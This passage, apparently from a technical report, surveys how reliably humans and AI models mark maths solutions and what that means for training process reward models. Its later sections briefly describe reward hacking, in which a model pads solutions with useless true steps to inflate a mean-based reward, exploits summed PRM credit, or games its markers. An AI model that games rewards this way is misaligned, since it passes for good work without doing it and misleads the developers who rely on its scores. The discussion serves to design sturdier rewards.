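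| Mean difference | Whether the newcomer is lenient (+) or severe (−) | (80 − 70)/100 | +0.10 |
| Mean absolute difference | Average distance between the two labels | 22/100 | 0.22 |
| Intraclass correlation | Share of the variation in labels that comes from the steps | 0.192/(0.192 + 0.003 + 0.157) | 0.55 |

The 0.702 in the kappa calculation is the agreement expected if both people kept their totals for each label but assigned the labels at random: 10% × 6% + 10% × 8% + 80% × 86%. For the mean difference, the newcomer's labels add up to 80 and the senior's to 70. The intraclass correlation splits the variance of the labels into three parts: 0.192 from differences between steps, 0.003 from the newcomer's general leniency, and 0.157 from all other disagreement. The last three statistics also make the debatable assumption that the gap between wrong and neutral is the same size as the gap between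 neutral and good.

Bramley (2007), in *Quantifying marker agreement*, advises exam boards to report exact agreement and the number of responses, then the mean and spread of the differences between marks. He rejects kappa because a board already expects its markers to do better than chance and wants to know how far they fall short of perfection. He also warns against ordinary correlation, because if a marker always gives one mark too many, their marks correlate perfectly with the senior examiner's but never match them.

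Bramley's advice suits questions where candidates' marks vary a good deal. Step labels vary much less because most steps are correct, so chance alone would produce 70% agreement in the table above. The newcomer agreed with the senior on 83% of the steps, but identified only four of the ten that the senior marked wrong.

### When nearly every step is correct

Two hypothetical labellers give only yes/no labels. One accepts every step without reading it. The other is careful, catching 80% of wrong steps and accepting 95% of correct ones. How often each agrees with the true labels depends on the proportion of steps that are wrong.

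| | Half the steps wrong | 5% of the steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50% agreement, kappa 0 | 95% agreement, kappa 0 |
| Careful labeller | 87.5% agreement, kappa 0.75 | 94.3% agreement, kappa 0.55 |

When 5% of the steps are wrong, the labeller who reads nothing has higher exact agreement than the careful labeller. Developers can use kappa to detect this, but kappa also changes with the share of wrong steps. The careful labeller's kappa falls from 0.75 to 0.55 even though their work is equally good in both columns, so developers can't safely compare kappas from datasets with different shares of wrong steps.

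A developer who has definitive labels can avoid both problems by reporting the share of wrong steps that labellers catch and the share of correct steps they reject. Neither figure depends directly on how common wrong steps are.

### From item marks to grades

Exam candidates care less about whether markers agree on one question than about whether their own grade is right. In a 2018 update of their work for Ofqual, Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million marking events from the summer 2017 exams, nearly all on seeds, covering 453 components (separate papers or units) from four boards. For the 86 qualifications with complete data, they estimated the chance that a candidate received the definitive grade, meaning the grade the definitive marks would give.

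That chance ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, the chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95.

To get from questions to grades, Rhead and colleagues took the difference between the examiner's mark and the definitive mark on every seed. For each question they calculated the mean difference, μ, and the variance, V. For an exam with n questions:

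mean difference = μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ

standard deviation = √(V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ)

They then treated the total difference as normally distributed and worked out how often it would carry a candidate across a grade boundary.

The table compares a 100-mark paper of 20 questions with a qualification made up of three such papers. It assumes that the differences on each question average zero and have a standard deviation of half a mark, and that candidates' marks are spread evenly across each grade.

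| | One paper | Three papers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the total | 2.2 marks | 3.9 marks |
| As a share of the maximum mark | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Width of a grade | 10 marks | 30 marks |
| Chance of the definitive grade | 82% | 90% |

Three papers are more reliable than one because some of the errors cancel. But if the grade boundaries for the three papers were only 15 marks apart, the chance would fall to 79% with the same marking. Part of the gap between mathematics and English may therefore come from how widely each exam spreads candidates' marks.

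Leniency doesn't cancel out in this way. If examiners gave an average of 0.1 marks too many on each of the 60 questions, candidates would gain six marks, which is more than the standard deviation. Similarly, when a developer adds up step labels, random mistakes matter less as solutions get longer, but a lenient labeller still inflates every total.

The formula for the standard deviation also assumes that errors on different questions are independent, which is reasonable when different examiners mark different questions. But one labeller usually labels a whole solution, where mistakes tend to cluster, so the formula would make the total look more reliable than it is.

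Seeds that are easier to mark than live responses would make marking look more reliable than it is. In the example, if the standard deviation were 0.3 marks for seeds and 0.5 for live responses, the calculation would give a 94% chance of the definitive grade when the true chance was 90%. Rhead and colleagues recommend choosing seeds from the whole range of marks, including zero and full marks. A board that used only middling answers to a ten-mark question would not learn how examiners mark the best and worst ones.

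In an earlier study of papers from summer 1994, *The reliability of marking of general certificate of secondary education scripts*, Newton (1996) also found the marking of mathematics extremely reliable, but that of English was notably less so. He argued that some inconsistency in marking English has to be accepted if candidates are asked to write at length.

Few new official figures have appeared since 2018. An article in FE News calls the 2018 report the only public source on the reliability of grades for whole qualifications. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* reports that schools and candidates requested reviews for 2.7% of GCSE component entries in summer 2025, down from 3.1% a year earlier. But this rate measures how often marks are challenged, which depends on fees and on how close candidates are to a grade boundary as well as on the marking.

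### Errors and defensible marks

Rhead and colleagues count any departure from the definitive mark as a difference, even if another senior examiner would have defended it. They point out that their probabilities would be higher if the boards recorded every legitimate mark for a response.

*A study of hard-to-mark responses* looked at why examiners disagree. Seven groups of experienced examiners marked biology and English language papers that had already gone through a review of marking. The researchers picked out 120 responses with unusual patterns of marks, discussed them with the examiners, and counted how often each of two kinds of error and two kinds of uncertainty contributed to the disagreement. Only uncertainty can leave a response with more than one defensible mark. The last column of the table gives an equivalent for step labels.

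| Cause | Biology (64 responses) | English (56 responses) | A similar case in step labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ignoring the procedure | 21 | 15 | Labelling steps after the first error, when the instructions say to stop |
| Error: a lapse of attention | 23 | 2 | Reading "3x² − 12x" and not noticing that the 9 is missing |
| Uncertainty about what the response means | 51 | 35 | The model writes "y = 0" and may mean that the derivative is zero |
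| Uncertainty about what the standard requires | 15 | 48 | The model skips a justification, and the rubric doesn't say whether it may |

The counts add up to more than the number of responses because many responses had several causes of disagreement. In one biology answer, a candidate wrote that the blood "vasoconstricts", though it is the vessels that constrict. Some examiners spotted the keyword and wrongly gave the mark. In a genetics answer, examiners couldn't tell whether a handwritten letter was F or f, which stand for different versions of a gene. Another candidate listed two correct features of fungal cells and two wrong ones. The mark scheme had no rule for this, so some examiners gave two marks and others gave one.

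These counts can't show how common each cause is in ordinary marking, because the researchers chose responses that had caused trouble. The difference between subjects is more informative. The biology examiners mostly disagreed about what a candidate meant, while the English examiners mostly disagreed about what counts as good. Labelling a line of algebra is probably more like marking biology, but labelling a long informal argument may be more like marking English.

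The study also found that examiners who could see the original mark tended to stay close to it, so their marks varied less. If a second labeller can see the first one's labels, the measured agreement will be too high.

### Mathematicians judging proofs

A long solution by a reasoning model looks more like a proof than an answer to a two-mark exam question, and some research has examined how far mathematicians agree about proofs. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

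The researchers then showed the mathematicians who had accepted the proof a reason others gave for rejecting it. Most kept their original judgement. If they had overlooked a flaw, more would presumably have changed their minds. It looks as though they saw the same gap and didn't think it mattered.

Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. One argument is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical proof*, a seminar talk, disputes that the data support it. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. There was strong consensus that the proofs using standard methods were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, and they knew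 that colleagues might not share their view.

People can agree that a proof is valid and still disagree about how good it is. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to rate a single proof for aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility, and found widespread disagreement on all four. A PRM's developer should expect much better agreement on "is this step valid?" than on "is this a good step?", and OpenAI's positive label covered both questions.

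Scores can depend on more than the text. In Moore's *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), four mathematicians gave six students' proofs marks out of ten, and they often considered how well the student seemed to understand the mathematics. Ma and colleagues use a separate mark scheme for every problem because, they say, partial credit is subjective.

Mathematicians also judge the same proof differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs* (Miller, Infante and Weber, 2018), nine mathematicians at one American university read short proofs in number theory and related topics. Some versions left out small pieces of the argument. One proof begins with a prime n² + 1 greater than 5, and the shortened version omits the remark that n must therefore be even. The researchers first told the mathematicians that a colleague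 had presented the shortened proofs in a lecture, and later that a student had written them.

*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) uses the same interviews. Most of the mathematicians accepted a proof from a colleague but were more critical of the same text from a student. One said she read a colleague's proof assuming it would be correct. Another thought the gap would be an advantage in a textbook, because it would make students think.

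Everyone heard about the colleague first, so some of the extra criticism may have come from reading the proof a second time, or from guessing what the interviewer was interested in. Nine people are too few to estimate the size of the effect. Even so, a labelling project can easily hide the name of the model that wrote a solution and specify the imagined reader in its rubric, since the choice of reader determines which gaps are acceptable.

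### How far ProcessBench's experts agreed

Most of the PRM results above come from ProcessBench, so the quality of its labels matters. Its annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed a test (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, *PROCESSBENCH*, 2024). They still hesitated over the olympiad problems until the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers also had a language model re-divide the solutions into steps, because some were split into many incomplete fragments and others into a few long paragraphs.

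Three experts looked for the first error in each solution. If they didn't all agree, a fourth joined, then a fifth if needed, until three agreed. The researchers discarded a solution if no three of the five experts agreed. The table shows how often the first three agreed on the remaining solutions, and how often a solution with a correct final answer contained a wrong step.

| Source of problems | First three agreed: solutions with an error | First three agreed: sound solutions | Right answers with a wrong step |
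|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 67% | 96% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59% | 92% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 85% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 48% | 80% | 51.8% |

Experts agree less often on flawed solutions, partly because they have to pick the same step from an average of five to nine, while a sound solution has only one right label.

The table leaves out the solutions that caused the most disagreement. The first three experts agreed on 66% of the 3,400 solutions in the benchmark. But the researchers had discarded about 30% of the solutions they started with, so the first three experts probably agreed on only about 46% of the full set.

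That 46% also implies that some solutions divided the experts far more than others. If every solution were equally difficult, and each expert independently found the right label 77% of the time, three experts would all be right on 46% of solutions, and five experts would fail to produce three right answers on only about 8%. The actual discard rate was nearly four times as high. Zheng and colleagues don't report why some solutions were more divisive, but they counted a missing justification as an error, and the work on proofs suggests that experts would differ about when a justification is necessary.

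Discarding those solutions gives a benchmark cleaner labels, but it has the same effect as using easy seeds. A PRM's score on ProcessBench measures how well it finds errors that experts can agree on, and it could do much worse on everything else.

Each AI proof in Ma and colleagues' newer set gets a single mark out of seven, so the set's figures aren't comparable with agreement on the first error. Experts marked the proofs with a scheme written for each problem, and 87.5% of their marks fell within a point of each other. In studies that Rhead and colleagues collected from other countries, markers of six-mark items, many of them essays, were within one mark of each other 87% to 98% of the time. The experts therefore agreed about as well as the less consistent of those markers.

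### What to do with divided labels

Suppose that three out of four labellers accept a step. A majority vote turns this into a label of 1, while a soft label records it as 0.75. With the soft label, the usual training loss for a PRM that gives the step a probability p is:

loss = −0.75 log p − 0.25 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p is 0.75, so training pulls the PRM's score towards the labellers' vote.

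Which label is better depends on why the fourth labeller disagreed. If labellers are each right 90% of the time, make independent mistakes, and started with no reason to think the step right or wrong, the odds that it is correct are 81 to 1, or about 99%. The majority label is then nearly right, and 0.75 is far too low. If the step is ambiguous, and careful readers would always split three to one over what it means, 0.75 describes that split well and a label of 1 hides the ambiguity.

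A project could add an "unclear" label for steps that labellers can't interpret. It should be separate from OpenAI's neutral label, which also covered steps that are correct but make no progress. Some labellers will use the unclear label to avoid hard decisions, so the seeds should include steps that look difficult but have a definite answer. The developer can leave unclear steps out of training or teach the PRM to recognise them. Leaving them out is simpler, but the PRM will still have to score such steps in use.

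### A PRM that predicts its own reliability

An ordinary PRM gives each step one number. A score of 0.75 could be a well-supported estimate of a 75% chance of success, or little more than a guess. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* describes BetaPRM, which gives a second number to distinguish these cases.

BetaPRM learns from rollouts, with 16 completions from each step. Standard training would turn 12 successes into a soft label of 0.75. BetaPRM instead predicts a whole distribution for the chance of success, with a mean μ and a concentration κ, and training rewards it for making the observed count of 12 out of 16 likely. The standard deviation of the prediction is:

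σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

When the mean μ is 0.75, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.19, and a concentration of 40 gives 0.07. An extra term in the training loss penalises high concentration when the mean is far from the observed success rate.

The researchers trained BetaPRM and a standard PRM on the same data, starting from each of four base models, and had them choose among 16 solutions to maths problems with images. On average, BetaPRM picked a right answer 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain may come from how it chose, because it marked down solutions with many uncertain steps, while the standard PRM averaged its scores. The two were about equally good at finding wrong steps, with F1 scores that never differed by more than 1.2 points.

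The reliability estimate was more useful for deciding when to stop. In a second experiment, the system generated solutions in batches and stopped once a cautious score for the best one exceeded an optimistic score for every rival. Otherwise it went back to an uncertain step in a promising rival and retried from there. Compared with always generating 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and slightly raised accuracy on all four test sets. When the researchers replaced the learned reliability with a rough estimate from a standard PRM's score, accuracy fell in all eight comparisons and token use rose in seven.

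BetaPRM is trained on counts of successful completions, so its predictions don't measure disagreement between people. But the same method would work with counts of the labellers who accept each step. If the predicted mean were 0.5, high concentration would then indicate a step that reliably divides labellers, and low concentration would indicate one where the PRM can't predict their votes. The developer could settle the first by clarifying the rubric and the second by collecting more labels. Nobody seems to have trained a PRM this way, and it would need several labels per step on at least part of the data.

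### When averaging is wrong

Soft labels and majority votes both assume that the labellers are answering the same question. For *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades* (2011), 202 scientists and educators graded a student who had written only 16/64 = 1/4. More than 77% gave full marks, but a sizeable minority did not. Everyone could see that the answer was correct, but they disagreed about whether a correct answer is enough. AQA and Qualifications Scotland have opposite rules about this.

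A soft label of 0.77 for this answer would not be the probability of anything a developer wants to know, and it would depend on who was grading. If 80% of applied mathematicians and 40% of pure mathematicians would accept a certain gap in a proof, a team with equal numbers of each would give it a soft label of 0.6, and a team of applied mathematicians would give it 0.8. A majority vote has the same problem, since both of these teams would accept the gap but a team of pure mathematicians would reject it.

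Developers can look for this kind of disagreement in their own data. Careless mistakes are scattered, but labellers with different standards split the same way whenever a particular feature comes up, such as a skipped justification or an answer without working. Developers can also show each labeller the other's reason, as Inglis and colleagues did. Someone who missed a sign error will usually correct the label, while someone with a different standard will usually defend it.

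When a developer finds such a division, somebody has to choose a rule, write it into the rubric and ask for new labels on the steps it affects. Adding more labellers won't settle the disagreement. If both standards are useful, for example one for a quick explanation and one for a formal proof, the developer can keep two sets of labels and specify which standard the PRM should apply.

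## Using AI models as markers

Better rules and regular checks improve human labels, but people can't produce enough of them for training. Suppose a developer trains a model for 1,000 rounds, with 250 problems in each round and 16 attempts at each problem. At five minutes each, marking these 4 million solutions would take people about 333,000 hours, or 185 years of full-time work. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports the cost of using models to mark olympiad proofs in May 2026. At those prices, marking all 4 million solutions would cost about $650,000 with Claude Opus 4.7 and about $6,400 with GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download. Most labels therefore have to come from models, while people label the smaller samples that developers use to train and check those models.

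### Four designs

The AI marker that uses the least computation is a PRM, which scores each step but gives no reasons. A critique model writes an analysis before it gives a verdict. This takes more computation, but it helped Xiong and colleagues' judges find errors, and a person can read the analysis to see where the marker went wrong.

Many developers also give the marker a reference solution, a rubric or both. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a platform for testing models on competition mathematics in which a model also writes the rubric. The prompt requires a seven-point rubric, with at least four points for the main ideas, at most three for routine work, and parallel checkpoints for other valid methods. The model must also treat the official solution as correct and never claim that it contains errors. This instruction would be risky in physics, where Ansari and colleagues found many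 faulty reference solutions.

The best way to use a marking scheme depends on the model. In Ma and colleagues' tests, o3 marked most accurately when it could give equal credit for methods outside the scheme, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when they had to follow the scheme literally. When the researchers gave o3 newly generated schemes instead of the experts' schemes, its marks differed more from the experts' marks, which confirms that part of the benefit of a scheme comes from using the same one as the experts.

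A developer can also run the marker several times and take the median or the most common mark. For Ma and colleagues' o3 marker, the median of five passes was 0.93 points from the experts' marks on average, compared with 0.98 for a single pass. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs* tests a more elaborate method called MABGrader. The model first argues for every possible mark from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair these marks are, one at a time, returning most often to those that look promising or have had few ratings. For all four models tested, the method's marks agreed with the experts' at least as well as a majority vote of 16 passes did, and for two models they agreed much better. However, the test had only 48 solutions, and the researchers had tuned the method's settings.

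### Marking students' work

Three studies compare AI and human marks on real students' work. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) used short tests from two undergraduate courses in Brussels. *Image-native automated scoring of handwritten mathematical responses* (Song, Oh and Kim, 2026) used published answers to AP Calculus exams, which American school students can take for university credit. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used high-school exam answers on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. The table includes weighted kappa, a version of kappa that treats a two-mark difference as four times as serious as a one-mark difference.

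| | Vanhoyweghen and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 6 questions, 30 answers each | 136 question parts, 3 answers each | 14 problems, 16 answers each |
| AI marker | GPT-5.1, median of 5 passes | o1, median of 7 passes | Four models |
| Material supplied | Worked solution and detailed marking key | Official rubric, no solution | Reference solution with marks for each step |
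| AI and human marks | Weighted kappa 0.50 to 0.91 | 83% exact, weighted kappa 0.88 | 26% to 38% exact |
| Two human markers | Weighted kappa 0.70 to 0.96 | Not reported | 82% exact, on 50 answers |
| Direction of AI errors | Usually within the range of the two human marks | 52 answers too high, 17 too low | Tended to be too generous |

The 83% and the 38% may reflect similar agreement per mark, because the answers carry different numbers of marks. An AP question part carries about 2.4 marks on average, while the four answers that Mao and colleagues discuss in detail are out of 14. If their other problems are also out of 14 and markers decide each mark separately, both figures correspond to about 93% agreement per mark, and the human markers' 82% corresponds to nearly 99%. This suggests that the AI markers disagreed with people about five times as often per mark as people disagreed with each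 other, though the calculation is rough because mistakes can cancel out within a total.

In the AP study, o1 matched the official mark on 99% of answers from high-scoring students but only 75% of those from other students. It gave at least one mark to 27 of the 89 answers that officially earned none, partly because it sometimes credited work the student had scribbled out. The answers and their official marks were already public, so o1 may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate its agreement with the official marks.

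Another reason the Brussels figures may be too high is that the human markers could see GPT-5.1's marks and reasons before giving their own, which probably drew their marks towards the model's. When they marked without this help, they typically differed from GPT-5.1 by one mark out of ten, about as much as they differed from each other. But in about 3% of the comparisons with GPT-5.1, the gap was larger than those between two people. Even with people checking every mark, the system saved about 23% of marking time, although the confidence interval runs from 1% to 41%.

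The marking key needed more revision than any other part of the Brussels system. An early version gave four marks for "factoring correctly" in a question about a limit, and GPT-5.1 awarded them for any factorisation, even one unrelated to the limit. The researchers learned to divide solutions into steps worth two or three marks and to list acceptable alternatives. Agreement was still low on one question because both human markers expected a step that wasn't in the key.

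Mao and colleagues also had the same models mark AI-written answers to the same problems. Exact agreement rose from 38% to 68% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 38% to 58% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. This is encouraging for reward labelling, where AI writes the solutions. But these answers came from small models, and their mistakes fell into more recognisable groups than the students' mistakes. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

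### Marking proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 AI-written proofs that experts had marked out of 7. Models had to sort the proofs into four categories (correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect) without a reference solution or rubric. The most accurate model, o3, chose the right category 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

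The same paper reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between human marks and those of another AI marker. That marker had a reference solution and guidelines, but the larger difference is that the correlations compare whole models' average marks, each over 30 problems. If random errors on single proofs have a standard deviation of 2 marks, averaging over 30 proofs reduces it to less than 0.4. Such averages are accurate enough for ranking models, but a training reward depends on the mark for each solution. On single proofs, the marker sometimes missed serious logical errors or marked down correct but unusual solutions.

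*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs* planted errors in correct solutions to six olympiad problems, choosing how many marks the errors should lose. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions, and their agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Providing the solution and scheme together raised the models' weighted kappa by 0.06 on average, but it made some smaller models worse, because they often couldn't follow the reference solution and invented details. Of four models examined more closely, three gave over a mark too many on average, and one gave slightly too few.

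Grayzel tested a simpler decision, pass or fail, on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, counting a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass. The models had a reference solution but no problem-specific marking scheme. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 85.5% of proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, at a hundredth of the price, averaged 85.1% over four runs. Failing every proof would have given 71.5% agreement, which makes both figures less impressive.

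Experts don't always agree about proofs either. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, human graders agreed 94% of the time on whether the final result was right, but only 67% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic.

### Do AI markers apply follow-through correctly?

None of these studies measured follow-through separately, but Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers where Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two. In 26 of them, the disagreement was about how heavily to penalise an error, and the model often gave follow-through credit that the rubric didn't allow.

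In one answer, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro identified the mistake, carried the error forward and gave 11 marks out of 14, while the expert gave 2.

An exam board might have chosen a mark between these. Gemini 3 Pro judged that the error left the later work just as hard, which would satisfy the Scottish condition for follow-through. But the last part asked for a proof of a given inequality, and the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one. Scottish markers would normally withhold the final mark in that case. The model had found the error but applied a more generous policy than this rubric's.

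Instructions may not fix this. When Mao and colleagues told the model to continue any unclear reasoning in the student's own direction before marking it, the share of answers with a gap of two marks or more rose from 29% to 34%.

A better test would keep the solution the same and change the scheme. The stationary-points solution with the missing 9 should get 2 marks out of 5 without follow-through and 4 with it. If the last point is also wrong, the solution should get 2 without follow-through and 3 with it. A marker that gives 4 in every case is ignoring both the scheme and the second error. A program could generate hundreds of these tests by changing one value and recalculating the rest, as Numbas does.

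### When several passes agree

Five passes by one model are much weaker evidence than five independent opinions, because the passes share the same training and prompt. Suppose that 8% of wrong solutions contain a kind of error the model usually misses, and that each pass accepts 90% of these solutions but only 5% of the other wrong ones. A single pass then accepts 11.8% of wrong solutions, and a majority vote of five passes accepts 8.0%. A vote of a hundred passes would also accept 8.0%, because voting removes random mistakes but not systematic ones.

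In Song and colleagues' study, the consistency of the seven runs was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the median mark agreed less well with the official marks, with an ordinary kappa of only 0.77. One answer that deserved no marks got 4 in six of the seven runs, so a majority vote would not have corrected the mistake.

Different models also make the same mistakes. Grayzel had three models mark all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. The reported precision and recall imply these counts:

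| Rule for passing a proof | Good proofs passed (of 341) | Bad proofs passed (of 659) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash passes it | 277 | 63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B passes it | 303 | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B passes it | 325 | 183 |
| At least two pass it | 311 | 107 |
| All three pass it | 265 | 45 |

If the models' mistakes were independent, all three would have passed only about 3 of the bad proofs, but they passed 45. Requiring all three to agree removed 18 of DeepSeek's 63 wrong passes, along with 12 correct passes. Some of the 45 may be borderline proofs or mistakes by the experts, but the three votes were worth much less than three independent opinions. Similarly, in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a committee of models had an average error of 21.6% of the available marks on 771 university exam questions, while Claude alone had 20.2%.

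A model may also miss faults in its own solutions. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many on average, but marked o3's proofs about right. DeepSeek-R1 gave its own proofs about a point too many, but it overmarked Gemini's by just as much. Developers should therefore be wary of using a model to mark solutions from its own family.

### Ofqual's position

Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker in the exams it regulates, because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions. *Using AI in marking* (January 2026), published by Ofqual, describes AI as promising for checking human markers and training new ones, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual is also concerned about bias, inaccuracy, and marks that nobody can properly explain when a student asks for a review.

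*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), the working paper behind this position, adds that agreement with human marks isn't enough to justify an AI marker. The exam board also needs evidence from the particular qualification that the marks reflect the skill in question. The same applies to rewards, since a reward's success on AP Calculus answers is only weak evidence that it will work on olympiad proofs.

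The requirement for human judgement applies less well to AI training. It rests partly on what students and the public expect, and a model in training has no such expectations. Students can challenge marks they think are too low, but nobody challenges a model's rewards, so the developer has to look for mistakes. Explanations of the marks help with this, even if no candidate will read them.

Bias may matter more in training than in exams, because random errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, while a systematic error pushes the model the same way every time. Ofqual worries about differences between groups of students, and a developer should look for differences between methods, writing styles and lengths of solution. Williamson also lists gaming as a risk, and *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) recommends investigating gaps between AI and human marks as a possible sign of gaming.

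### Checking an AI marker

Seeds can measure an AI marker's accuracy more precisely than a person's, because a model can mark thousands of them cheaply and without getting tired. If the error rate is 10%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for a model that marks 1,000 seeds, compared with 6 for a labeller who marks 25. Planted errors make good seeds because the developer knows where they are. The seeds should also include unaltered solutions from the model now in training, since Mao and colleagues' results show that accuracy can depend heavily on who wrote the work. The developer must keep all the seeds out of the marker's training data.

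The developer should rerun the same seeds after any change to the marker. Song and colleagues warn that a model update may change the marks even if the rubric and prompt stay the same. Marks can also vary without a planned update. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with experts ranged from 83% to 88% across Grayzel's four runs, perhaps partly because different companies' servers handled the requests.

Reusing the seeds makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an update turns 30 correct marks into wrong ones and 10 wrong marks into correct ones, so the error rate on 1,000 seeds rises from 10% to 12%. Because both versions marked the same seeds, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 points, and the rise is probably real. With a different set of seeds for each version, it would be 1.4 points, and the rise could be chance. The developer should also run the old version twice to see how many marks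 change without an update.

If people review the cases where passes disagree, they will catch some errors. Another zero-mark answer in the AP study got marks of 0 and 4 on alternate runs, which would be easy to flag. But Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no amount of spread between five passes that reliably separated mistakes from harmless variation. In Grayzel's data, a reviewer who looked only at split decisions would have missed the 45 bad proofs that all three models passed. Reviewers should therefore also mark a random sample of unanimous decisions, without seeing the AI marks first.

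Developers could also use AI to check human labellers' work, the role that Ofqual favours for it in marking. A model would label the same steps as the person, and a senior labeller would review those where the two disagreed. This could catch lapses of attention without giving the model the final decision.

### What a proof checker can settle

For some work, a developer can check correctness without relying on anyone's judgement. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program at its core checks every inference. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from its assumptions, so the developer doesn't need a second marker or a vote.

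Lean could check much of the stationary-points solution. It would reject the claim that the derivative is 3x² − 12x. It could also check the follow-through work, which amounts to saying that if 3x² − 12x = 0, then x = 0 or x = 4. This is true whatever the real derivative is. Someone would still have to decide whether the follow-through work deserves a mark, and whether dropping the 9 made the problem too easy.

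Lean can check only proofs written in Lean. In 2025, Ma and colleagues described automatic translation from ordinary mathematical writing as brittle. Grayzel expects most proofs to need marking in natural language until proof checkers cover the full range of research mathematics.

Better translation would not solve every problem. The Lean version of a question may not mean exactly the same as the original. A translator may also fill a gap in the argument, in which case Lean would accept the proof and the model would be rewarded for reasoning it never wrote. This can't happen if the model writes in Lean from the start, but Lean still won't check any informal reasoning the model did first, such as its plan for the proof.

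A correct proof can also use a poor method. Lean would accept a solution by differentiation or by repeated roots, and it would accept either one with fifty pointless steps added. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tries to compare proofs on qualities beyond correctness, but says there is no objective, easily measured definition of proof quality. It relies mainly on automatic substitutes, including AI judges. The independent check of those judges used one person and 22 pairs of proofs for each quality, so it gives only a rough idea of how well AI can judge the qualities Lean doesn't check.

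## Turning step labels into a training reward

An exam board ranks candidates by adding up their marks, and the same marks are available to everyone. A reward changes what a model does next, so a mark scheme that ranks people well can still make a poor reward. Suppose a scheme gives one mark for every correct statement. If all the candidates write about five lines, the scheme will probably rank the best one first. But a model trained on it could learn to write five hundred correct statements without solving the problem.

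### Five ways to combine the labels

Suppose a solution has T steps with labels r₁ to r_T, each 1 or 0, and the first error is at step k. A developer can turn the labels into one number in several ways:

- sum = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T
- mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T
- minimum = the smallest of r₁, r₂, …, r_T
- product = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T
- share before the first error = (k − 1)/T, or 1 if there is no error

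The table applies these to the stationary-points solution with the missing 9. The solution's steps are labelled 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 under whole-prefix labelling and 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 under follow-through. The last two columns show what happens if the solver adds five true but useless lines at the start, such as "The curve is a cubic".

| | Whole-prefix | Follow-through | Whole-prefix, padded | Follow-through, padded |
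|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share before the first error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The minimum and product are 0 under both conventions because both mark step 2 wrong. Padding triples both the mean under whole-prefix labels and the share of steps before the first error, but brings the solution no closer to the right answer.

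Padding can't raise the minimum or product of the step scores, but both give this solution zero, as an outcome reward does, which is the same score as a solution with no correct steps. The product also penalises length when a PRM gives scores between 0 and 1. If every step of a sound solution scores 0.98, the product is 0.90 for five steps and 0.36 for fifty.

### Summing against taking the minimum

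Training also has to divide the credit among the steps. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its own reward plus all the later ones, because an early decision affects what follows. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this summing is the main reason models learn to exploit PRMs. They replace the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and the steps after it get nothing.

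The table compares the two rules on the same solution, using follow-through labels with +1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one. Training would then compare these credits with those from other attempts at the same problem.

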